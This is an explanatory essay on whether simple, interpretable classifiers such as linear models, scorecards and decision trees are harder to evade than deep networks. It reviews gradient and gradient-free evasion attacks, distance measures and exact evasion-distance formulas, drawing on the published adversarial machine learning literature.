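# Are simple, interpretable classifiers harder to evade than deep networks?

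## What is an evasion attack, and which classifiers count as simple?

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong label. A classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each new input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Spammers evade filters by disguising telltale words, and malware writers do it by padding their files with harmless content. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of adjustable weights, are known to be easy to evade because a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can flip the label. Linear models, scorecards, rule lists and decision trees are thought to be harder to evade, mainly because the best-known attacks follow the slope of a model's output, and some of these models have no slope. Whether they are in fact harder to evade depends a good deal on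 how one defines an attack and a simple model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, written by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the model is already trained and the attacker changes only its input. An applicant who understates debts on a loan form is attempting evasion. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model itself is faulty. For example, a clerk might add invented loan histories to the bank's training records.

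An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong after someone has changed it within a stated limit. The earliest targets were simple models. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, but it took until 2013 for two groups to independently find an efficient way to construct them for neural networks.

### The evasion problem

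Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the problem in a form that fits any classifier c, with or without a slope. Given an input x and a way d of measuring distance, find the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

The evasion distance of an input x is the smallest distance from x at which the label changes. A model is hard to evade if this distance is large for most of the inputs it classifies correctly.

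Many experiments fix the size of the change instead. The attacker gets a perturbation budget ε and looks for the most damaging x′ within it:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack is its clean accuracy, and the share it still classifies correctly afterwards is its robust accuracy. The two formulations are compatible. If an input has an evasion distance of 0.1, no attack with a smaller budget can make the model misclassify it, but a perfect attacker with a larger budget can. In the budgeted version, the attacker tries to do more than just flip the label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, work that dates from 2013, point out that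 a defender can undo an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. An attacker therefore does better to push the input well past the boundary.

No real attacker is perfect, which complicates every comparison between models. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no closer x′ exists, which is much harder to get. If an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and an attack that works well on deep networks may be weak against trees.

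The formula also doesn't check whether the correct label stays the same, as it must in an evasion attack. It requires only the classifier's label to change. A borrower who pays off a debt and is then approved has not evaded the classifier, because repaying the debt changed the correct answer.

### Measuring the change

Suppose an attacker raises one feature of an input by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves a third alone. The size of that change depends on how distance is measured.

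| Distance | What it measures | Value here | A plain example of such a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 | A spammer may replace at most five words |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 7 | A forger may shift $5,000 in total across the lines of an account |
| L2 | Straight-line distance (square root of the summed squares) | 5 | A marker on a map may move up to 5 km in any direction |
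| L-infinity | Largest single change | 4 | Every pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, all at once |

An L0 limit leads an attacker to make a few changes of any size, while an L-infinity limit favours small changes across all features, so a model can hold up well under one distance and badly under another. Kantchelian and colleagues also note that when all features are yes-or-no items, as on many scorecards, minimising L1 or L2 amounts to minimising L0, and the L-infinity distance is 1 for any change, so it can't be used to distinguish small attacks from large ones.

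Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly, even for images. The distances suit tables of data even less. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on such tables, gives the example of a bank loan application, which mixes income with marital status, employment type and missing values. A change of one brightness level in a pixel is invisible, but a person checking the form can easily spot an altered entry. The entries also have different units, and there is no natural way to compare a change of 0.03 in a debt ratio with a change of 3,000 in income. Biggio and colleagues hold that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort. In their own application, detecting malicious PDF files, attackers could add content but could not feasibly remove it, and none of the four distances captures that restriction.

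### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. In Vassilev and colleagues' definition, this includes the training data, the architecture, the training settings and any defence around the model. An attack designed with knowledge of that defence is called an adaptive attack. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume this knowledge to test the worst case.

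A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the model's slope from many queries. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can still trace the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In what NIST calls a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as which features it uses but not its weights. Such an attacker can run a transfer attack by training a substitute model, called the surrogate, working out the attack on it, and using the result against the real target. Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on the target's own labels whenever the attacker can get them.

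The phrase "black box" has a different meaning in work on interpretability. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use it for a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. A deep network with publicly available weights is a black box in their sense, even though an attacker has white-box access to it. If a bank keeps a five-line scorecard secret, an attacker has only black-box access, even if the bank's staff can easily read it.

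### Gradient attacks

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. Suppose a toy spam filter computes the score 2a − b, where a is the rate of words about money in an email and b is the rate of words about work, and flags the email if the score is above zero. An email with a = 1.0 and b = 1.5 scores 0.5, so the filter flags it. Raising a by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, a slope of 2. Raising b by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01, a slope of −1. The gradient of the score is (2, −1), and it is the same for every email because the filter is linear. In a neural network, the slopes vary between inputs, but backpropagation, which computes slopes during training, can also compute these with little computation.

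A gradient attack uses these slopes to choose the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope. An L-infinity budget lets every feature move by up to ε, so the attacker moves each one by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. For the spam email, the loss rises as the score falls. With ε = 0.2, the attacker lowers a to 0.8 and raises b to 1.7, which brings the score to −0.1, and the email gets through. This single step is the most damaging change within the budget on a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but it only approximates that change on a neural network, because the slopes shift as the input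 moves.

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the slopes after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this for images, clipping every pixel back into the permitted range after each step. With a budget of 16 brightness levels they took 20 steps of one level each. The general form is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

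where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50,000 photographs and a standard image network. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but larger budgets then brought little further gain until the added noise began to destroy the picture itself. Iterated attacks found finer changes that fooled the network more often and left the image recognisable.

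PGD became a standard test largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it on neural networks from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A model can still withstand PGD and have adversarial examples if its gradient is missing or useless, a condition called gradient masking.

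Biggio and colleagues had already noticed that following the slope can lead the attacker into a region far from any training data, where the score is more or less arbitrary and the descent stalls. They added a term to the attack that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples. Their method works on any classifier with a differentiable score, meaning one that has a slope almost everywhere, but a decision tree's output isn't differentiable.

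Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation to evade a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. This shows that evasion happens without gradients, but the sample excludes pages that fooled the detector outright, so it cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks.

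### Models that a person can read

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. For tables of data the usual constraint is sparsity, since people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes between understanding a whole model, understanding its individual parts, and understanding the algorithm that trained it. The first, called simulatability, is the strictest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any model that meets this standard as meeting the other two. In the debate about evasion, a simple classifier is one small enough for a person to follow its whole decision.

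A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Anyone can follow a linear model with five weights, but a person can only read a linear spam filter with a weight for each of 50,000 words one word at a time. Scorecards are linear models with a few small whole-number weights. Rudin and colleagues give one for sleep apnoea: 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if the index is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. A patient who scores above 1 screens positive. A woman of 65 with an index of 32 and normal blood pressure scores 0 and screens negative. If she had hypertension, she would score 4 and screen positive.

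Additive models replace each weight with a curve, so the score is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. Linear models and scorecards are special cases. A doctor can plot the curve for blood glucose and see how much each level contributes to the predicted risk of diabetes. A reader can go through a model with forty curves one curve at a time, though hardly anyone could add up their contributions mentally.

Rule lists and decision trees work by conditions. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements in which the first rule that applies settles the matter. In a decision tree, each branching point tests a condition and each leaf holds an answer. Every rule list is a one-sided tree, and anyone can rewrite a tree as a rule list by writing out the path to each leaf. Here is a small tree for loan decisions, with income in thousands:

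| Debt ratio | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Below 30 | Refuse |
| Below 0.40 | 30 or more | Approve |
| 0.40 or more | Below 60 | Refuse |
| 0.40 or more | 60 or more | Approve |

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 42 falls in the third row, so the tree refuses the loan. The families of classifiers overlap, and this policy can also be written as a scorecard. The scorecard gives one point for a debt ratio below 0.40, one for an income of at least 30, and another for an income of at least 60, and it approves applicants with two or more points.

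Not every decision tree is readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, treats ordinary decision trees as simulatable, meaning a person can work through them by hand, only after limiting their depth. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* measures interpretability by the number of distinct conditions in a model. On the adult census dataset, an ordinary tree had about 414 conditions. A scorecard built with the paper's own method had 6 and was two percentage points less accurate.

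### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, each tree grows with some randomness and the trees vote. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, and the model adds up the numbers at the leaves that an input reaches. People use ensembles for their accuracy. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reported that a forest cut a single tree's error on a letter-recognition task from 12.4% to 3.4%. Rudin and colleagues attribute part of single trees' lower accuracy to the usual way of growing them, which never goes back to fix a bad split, and maintain that fully optimised trees match ensembles on many problems.

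Tree ensembles are clearly harder to read than single trees. Breiman, who invented random forests, graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, and called tracing the vote of 100 trees a "Herculean task". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) likewise groups boosted trees and random forests with deep networks as complex classifiers. Yet *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) lists the random forest beside linear regression and decision trees as inherently interpretable, and people debating evasion often call ensembles "simple" too. Ensembles do, like single trees, lack a useful gradient. They can also be readable if every boosted tree tests only a single feature, because the sum then reduces to one curve per feature, which is an additive model. Otherwise nobody can read a thousand trees,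 even if each is as small as the loan tree, so testing a forest's robustness doesn't show how robust a model that a loan officer could follow would be.

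## Why are simple classifiers said to resist gradient attacks?

### The claim in print

Writers usually present the claim as cautious advice or as a belief they go on to dispute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, argue against the belief that trees are more robust than deep networks. They note that trees lack a usable gradient and that people can read some of them, which "might lead to the belief that they are more robust". Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write that many people believe interpretable deep models withstand manipulation better, but that nobody has tested this comprehensively. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran tests because large transformer networks for tables "can be more susceptible to gradient attacks". They found these networks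 about as easy to evade as tree ensembles and other networks, and sometimes easier.

Official guidance is hedged too. In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies in other countries write that "there may be benefits to using simpler, more transparent models", but they are referring to explaining and auditing a model's outputs. On robustness, they write only that a model's architecture and number of parameters affect how it copes with changed inputs, without specifying the direction of the effect. The NCSC gives firmer advice in its own *Machine learning principles*, which tells developers to start with highly interpretable techniques where possible and to justify using a neural network. Patrick Hall, a practitioner who disclaims any security expertise, wrote in a 2019 essay for O'Reilly that models people can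 interpret "could be seen as harder to hack" because their workings are visible.

The boldest claims of robustness concern models that nobody could follow by hand. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) claims a complete defence against white-box attacks for an image classifier made of a deep network that ends in a random forest. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) credits the robustness of a deep image model to its "enhanced interpretability".

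Five separate arguments lie behind these statements, and they don't all cover the same models.

### No gradient to follow

A decision tree gives the same output throughout the region that a leaf covers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds where the output jumps. The same is true of rule lists, tree ensembles, and scorecards that award points for passing a threshold. On such a model, the fast gradient sign method multiplies the perturbation budget by the sign of a zero gradient, which is zero, and returns the original input unchanged. Logistic regression has a gradient everywhere, so this argument does not apply to it.

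Ding and colleagues trained ordinary image networks, then replaced the last few layers with a forest so that backpropagation could no longer pass from the output to the pixels. They distinguish this missing gradient from a hidden one. If a defender hides a network's gradient, it still exists and attackers can often approximate it, but a forest has no gradient to approximate.

Taken narrowly, the argument predicts only that gradient attacks fail, which is true almost by construction. To support the wider claim, it must also predict that gradient-free attacks need larger changes against trees than against networks. This wider prediction would be refuted if random or exact search could flip a tree's answer with changes as small as those that work against networks. A successful transfer attack from a differentiable surrogate would also refute it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis,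 Melis and colleagues, 2018) names such transfer as one way to attack trees and forests.

The small loan tree described earlier shows how much the two predictions differ. It rejects an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 42. Changing the ratio to 0.429 or the income to 42.1 doesn't change the decision, so both slopes are zero and a gradient attack fails at any budget. But an applicant who has seen the tree, or has tried a few values on an online form, can get the loan by reporting a ratio of 0.39, which is only 0.04 lower.

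Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found a similar gap in a phishing detector built with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. Averaged over a range of budgets, the detector's accuracy was about 0.98 under an attack that estimates gradients by slightly changing each feature, but about 0.36 under random search. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors for cars' internal networks, similarly reports that gradient attacks were highly effective against deep networks, while forged message contents had the stronger effect on trees.

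### A smaller, smoother model

The case for logistic regression has to rest on the size of its gradient. If an attacker may move every feature by up to ε, and ε is small, the loss can rise by at most about

ε · (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|)

where s₁ to sₙ are the slopes of the loss in each feature. A model with gentler slopes reacts less to the same change. Demontis and colleagues use an approximation of this kind to explain why attacks succeed. They conclude that success depends strongly on the complexity of the target, and that regularisation, a penalty during training that typically keeps weights small, can make a classifier more robust. The NCSC adds a point about capacity, meaning how complex a pattern the model can express. If the capacity is too high for the training data, the model behaves unreliably over a larger share of the possible inputs, and an attacker can look for errors there.

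If this explanation is right, evasion distance should grow as a model shrinks or as the penalty on its weights rises, and the smallest models should be harder to evade than deep networks trained on the same data. The test has to measure distance because a small gradient doesn't necessarily make a model harder to evade. In the toy spam filter, which flags an email when 2a − b is above zero, halving both weights halves the gradient of the score but doesn't change any decisions. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) warns that small gradients can create a false sense of security.

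Small models aren't always smooth. Even a decision tree with four leaves has an output that jumps at each threshold. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* notes that a small change to the feature at the root can send an input into a different subtree, and describes decision trees as not robust by default.

Researchers disagree about what linear models imply for this argument. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto consider the idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters fits random quirks in its training data. If that were so, according to the slides, linear models should not have adversarial examples, but they do. Thomas Tanay draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018). For a linear classifier that told handwritten 2s from 3s, the strength of regularisation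 determined whether the adversarial change was barely perceptible or obvious. Tanay concludes that even a linear model can overfit, and that its vulnerability is a symptom of this.

The argument would be weaker if robustness sometimes required complexity. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs tasks on which every classifier in some simple class is easy to evade with small changes across the features, while a more complex classifier resists them. In some examples, the robust classifier is exponentially more complex. These examples are theoretical, so they don't show how often real tasks are like this.

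### Inputs that are hard to alter

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives an attacker about 150,000 numbers to adjust, whereas the credit dataset in Djilani and colleagues' tests has 28 columns, and an altered row must satisfy nine constraints. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) describes tables as low-dimensional and largely discrete, so many of the tiny steps that an image attack takes are impossible there. The attacker cannot change some features, such as age and blood type (*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, 2025). Other features must stay plausible, and *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) rules out a person aged 200. Some tables are large, however. Djilani and colleagues left out a malware dataset with 24,222 features because the models they were testing could not handle it.

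This protection comes from the data, so a deep network that reads the same 28 columns gets it too. The choice of model matters only if one model uses fewer columns than another. A five-line scorecard gives the attacker at most five entries to change, though each probably has more effect on the score. If this argument is right, models for tables should be harder to evade than models for images, but simple and deep models should be nearly equally hard to evade on the same table unless the simple one ignores columns that the deep one uses. The argument is wrong if attackers can evade tabular models with little effort while respecting every constraint, or if models that use few columns take less effort to evade than models that use many.

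"Cheaply" here means at little cost to the attacker. Like Biggio and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) treats this cost as more important than similarity to the original input. It adds that some adversarial examples gain the attacker far more than others. A fraudster will put more effort into getting a $10,000 payment past a detector than a $10 one.

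Experiments that ignore the constraints cannot settle this argument. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports successful evasion of both XGBoost and transformers on network-traffic data, but the attack could change every feature freely. The paper cautions that the altered values may not be possible in real traffic.

### Meaningful features

A deep network can become accurate by learning patterns that happen to correlate with the right label in the training data but mean nothing to a person. An attacker can then change those patterns without changing anything a person would notice. A model built on features people understand should have fewer such patterns to exploit.

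In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested this idea on music. Their interpretable model rates a recording on seven qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then predicts eight emotion scores from those ratings with a linear layer. They compared it with an ordinary network and with a twin that had the same architecture but had never learned the seven qualities from human ratings. The comparison with the twin separates the effect of the features' meaning from the effect of the architecture. If the argument is right, fooling the model that learned from human ratings should take larger changes than fooling its twin, and those changes should be audible as changes in the music. Hoedt and colleagues report that the interpretable model was substantially more robust than a black-box one, but a deep network still computes its seven ratings,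 so the result doesn't carry over directly to a scorecard.

*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* relies on a correlation instead. Among the image models it compares, the more vulnerable ones scored lower on measures of interpretability. Some other difference between the models could explain both.

Baniecki and Biecek question whether the features in interpretable networks mean what they appear to mean. They took a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with stored image patches, and replaced the patches with pieces of car photographs. The network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. They tampered with the model rather than evading it, but the result suggests that a feature can look meaningful to people without being so.

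The columns of a table have names, which helps people interpret them, but a named feature can still correlate with the outcome by chance. Suppose that applicants who filled in a bank's form at night happened to default more often. A scorecard might then subtract a point for applications made at night, and a refused applicant could avoid the penalty by reapplying in the morning.

### People who can check

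Even if readability doesn't increase the evasion distance, it might help because someone who understands a model may notice when others are manipulating it. The NCSC gives this as a reason to prefer models whose behaviour developers can explain, since those developers can detect anomalies and better predict how the model will react to unfamiliar inputs. Hall proposes running a transparent model alongside a complex one. If their predictions differ too much, the organisation uses the transparent model's answer or passes the case to a person, and records a possible attack. Hall also warns that a determined attacker may come to know an overly complex model better than its owners do.

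*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites research with a major bank to argue that manual checks could deflect attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. Most people can tell whether someone has altered a picture, but a row of a table is harder to read, and an expert is likely to look mainly at the few columns that seem important. The paper's attack therefore mainly changes the other columns. This works only if the model gives weight to columns that the expert neglects, which a short scorecard may not do.

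To test this argument fairly, researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same mix of genuine and manipulated cases. One group would use a readable model and the other an opaque one, and the researchers would count how many manipulations each group catches. The argument fails if reviewers with the readable model catch no more manipulations, or if that model helps attackers more than it helps reviewers.

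### The early dissent

In early 2015, after press coverage of images that fool deep networks, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, objected that nearly all machine learning algorithms share the weakness. His post, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, gives examples from simple models. In a logistic regression with thousands of features, an attacker can alter one feature alone, either by setting a numerical feature to an extreme value or by slightly shifting one that has a very high weight. A person who can take in only a few features at a time might not notice. In a decision tree, switching one yes-or-no feature can send an input to the wrong leaf. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tested such single switches on small trees and found steep drops in accuracy.

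These examples bear on several of the arguments, since the attack on the tree needs no gradient and the attack on the regression may escape a human check. As thought experiments, they show that simple models have adversarial examples, but Lipton measured no evasion distances, so they can't show which kind of model is harder to evade. Lipton also conceded that images differ in one crucial way, because pixel values have a fixed range, and that attackers often lack access to the model. A spammer, for example, can see which emails Google's filter catches but is unlikely to obtain the filter itself. In April 2015, Lipton repeated in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* that linear classifiers and trees can be "similarly susceptible", and questioned whether a linear model with a million features, or a very large tree, is readable at all.

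In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow called it a myth that deep learning is more vulnerable to adversarial examples than other methods. He reported adversarial examples for every model tested so far, including nearest neighbour, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The most resistant technique he and others had studied was deep learning with adversarial examples added to the training data. He also rejected the idea that attackers need access to the model, since transfer attacks work without it. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already complained that people saw adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". Tanay and Griffin (2016) disagreed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, arguing that linear classifiers do not always have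 the problem and that, when they do, their adversarial examples differ from those of deep networks.

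## How easily is a linear classifier evaded?

A short formula gives the exact evasion distance for a linear classifier, because the best attack is known. For most other models, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on that distance.

### The distance formulas

In symbols, a linear classifier computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the label. If an attacker adds a change r to the input, the new score is

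f(x + r) = f(x) + w·r

The attacker reaches the boundary, where the score is zero, when w·r equals −f(x). The evasion distance is the size of the smallest r that satisfies this, and it depends on the norm used to define the attacker's limit.

Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε in the helpful direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L1 limit, the attacker has a total amount of change to spend. Each unit shifts the score by the weight of the feature it goes to, so the attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight. Under an L2 limit, the best change moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Setting each shift equal to |f(x)| gives the distances:

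| Limit | Best attack | Evasion distance |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Move every feature by the same amount | \|f(x)\| ÷ sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm of w) |
| L2 | Move each feature in proportion to its weight | \|f(x)\| ÷ square root of the summed squared weights (the L2 norm of w) |
| L1 | Move only the feature with the largest weight | \|f(x)\| ÷ largest absolute weight |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the L2 formula from geometry. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest path from an input to the boundary is perpendicular to it. Moving the input by exactly this distance puts it on the boundary, so the attacker has to move it very slightly further to flip the label.

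The toy spam filter described earlier has the score 2a − b, and the example email scores 0.5. Its L-infinity distance is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17, so a budget of 0.2 was enough to get it through. Its L2 distance is 0.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.22, and its L1 distance is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25. In the L1 attack, the spammer leaves b alone and lowers the rate of words about money from 1.0 to just under 0.75.

Because the gradient of a linear score is w at every input, a single step finds the best attack. DeepFool turns this into a good approximate attack on neural networks. It treats the network as linear around the current input, takes the step given by the formula for a linear model, and repeats until the label changes. On average, its changes to the input were about a fifth the size of those from the fast gradient sign method, and about a tenth or less on large photographs.

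An input is hard to push over a linear classifier's boundary if its score is large relative to the weights, which depends on the data as well as the model. Small weights alone don't protect a model, because shrinking all the weights and the constant by the same factor leaves every input's distance from the boundary unchanged. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that linear models are vulnerable to L2 attacks on datasets whose classes are not well separated, because the attacker can push many of the inputs across the boundary.

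The formulas also assume that every feature can move freely in either direction. If attackers can only add content, as with malicious PDF files, they can use only the features whose increase lowers the score. If a feature reaches the end of its range, they must move on to the next best one. Such restrictions can only increase the distance.

### Many small weights or a few large ones

Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, an input has a score of 0.4, and the attacker can move any feature across the full range in the direction that helps evasion. Model A has 100 weights of size 0.1. Model B has five weights of size 0.447 and 95 weights of zero. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1.

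| Limit | Model A (100 weights of 0.1) | Model B (5 weights of 0.447) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| L1 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Features changed (L0) | 5 | 1 |

Under the L2 limit, the models are equally hard to evade. An attacker who changes every feature slightly has to shift each by only 0.04 to evade A, but by 0.18 to evade B, because B has fewer weights through which small shifts can add up. B is much easier to evade by changing a few features a lot. Moving one feature of B by 0.9 lowers the score by just over 0.4 and flips the label. In A, moving one feature across its whole range lowers the score by only 0.1. Four such moves bring the score exactly to zero, so the attacker needs a fifth to cross the boundary.

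Model B is sparse enough for a person to read. That sparsity makes it about 4.5 times as hard to evade as A under the L-infinity limit and about 4.5 times as easy under the L1 limit, so whether a readable model is easier to evade depends on what the attacker can do. Experiments on images mostly use L-infinity or L2 limits, but a person filling in a loan form is more likely to falsify one or two entries than to adjust all of them slightly. Scorecards and other sparse linear models are mostly used on data like loan forms, where sparsity makes them easier to evade. The example assumes that both models give the input the same score, but in practice a model that drops 95 features may give quite different scores and may be less accurate.

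In published results, whether sparse or evenly spread weights make a linear classifier harder to evade depends on the attack. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) includes a theorem that choosing a linear classifier's weights for the best accuracy under an L-infinity attack leads to a sparse model. For L2 attacks, a dense model can be nearly optimal under some assumptions about the data. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied attackers who try to change few features. They measured how evenly a model spreads its weights by dividing the average absolute weight by the largest one. Model A scores 1, the maximum, and model B scores 0.05. In their tests on spam and PDF malware, a classifier trained for evenly spread weights held up best as the attacker changed more features. However, the measure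 didn't rank every classifier correctly on the PDF files. It takes all weights into account, but the attacker could only add keywords.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the L-infinity case to explain why adversarial examples exist at all, in deep networks as well as linear models. Take a linear score with n weights of average absolute size m. An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the helpful direction shifts the score by

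ε · m · n

This change has an L-infinity size of ε for any number of features n, but its effect on the score grows with n. On a table with 28 columns, moving every feature by 0.007 shifts the score by about 0.2m. On a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, it shifts the score by more than 1,000m. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.007 is less than two of the 255 brightness levels.

The small changes have to be coordinated. If an attacker moves each feature of model A by 0.04 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.4, enough to reach the boundary. If each feature instead moves by 0.04 up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by only about 0.04. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise and still be easy to evade, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues considered noise an inefficient way to train a model against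 attacks.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits. It rose to 99% after one gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 for no ink to 1 for full ink. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

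Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that deep networks fail for the same reason. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. If the whole network is therefore nearly linear around an input, changing that input by a single step, computed as if the network were linear, should fool it. With this step, a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the digits. A network of radial basis functions, which respond strongly only near certain stored points and are much less linear, misclassified 55.4%.

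Goodfellow and colleagues also compared different models' mistakes on adversarial examples computed for the maxout network. When a linear classifier got one of these wrong too, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis network. They took this as a sign that the deep network had learned something close to the linear classifier, but acknowledged that this did not explain all the shared mistakes.

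They concluded from this that deep networks have an advantage over linear classifiers. A linear score that separates the classes has the same slope everywhere, so an attacker can follow that slope from any input. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that is flat around the training examples and changes between them. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find such a function, but training on adversarial examples reduced the maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

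### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but reject linearity as the explanation. They object to the formula because the score also grows with the number of features. If an image has 50 times as many pixels, with similar values and weights, the attack shifts the score 50 times as far, but the score was already about 50 times as large. The ratio between the two, which determines the evasion distance, stays the same.

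They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, adding a little noise, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attacker needed a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the higher resolution did not make the digits easier to attack.

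Enlarging a picture repeats information that is already in it, so the experiment does not cover every way a problem can gain features. If each new feature is as informative as the old ones, the score grows as fast as the attack's effect on it, and Tanay and Griffin are right. But a model can also reach a given accuracy by adding up many weak clues that each differ only slightly between the classes. An attacker can then reverse each clue by changing it very slightly. In that case, the number of features matters because it allows the model to rely on such clues.

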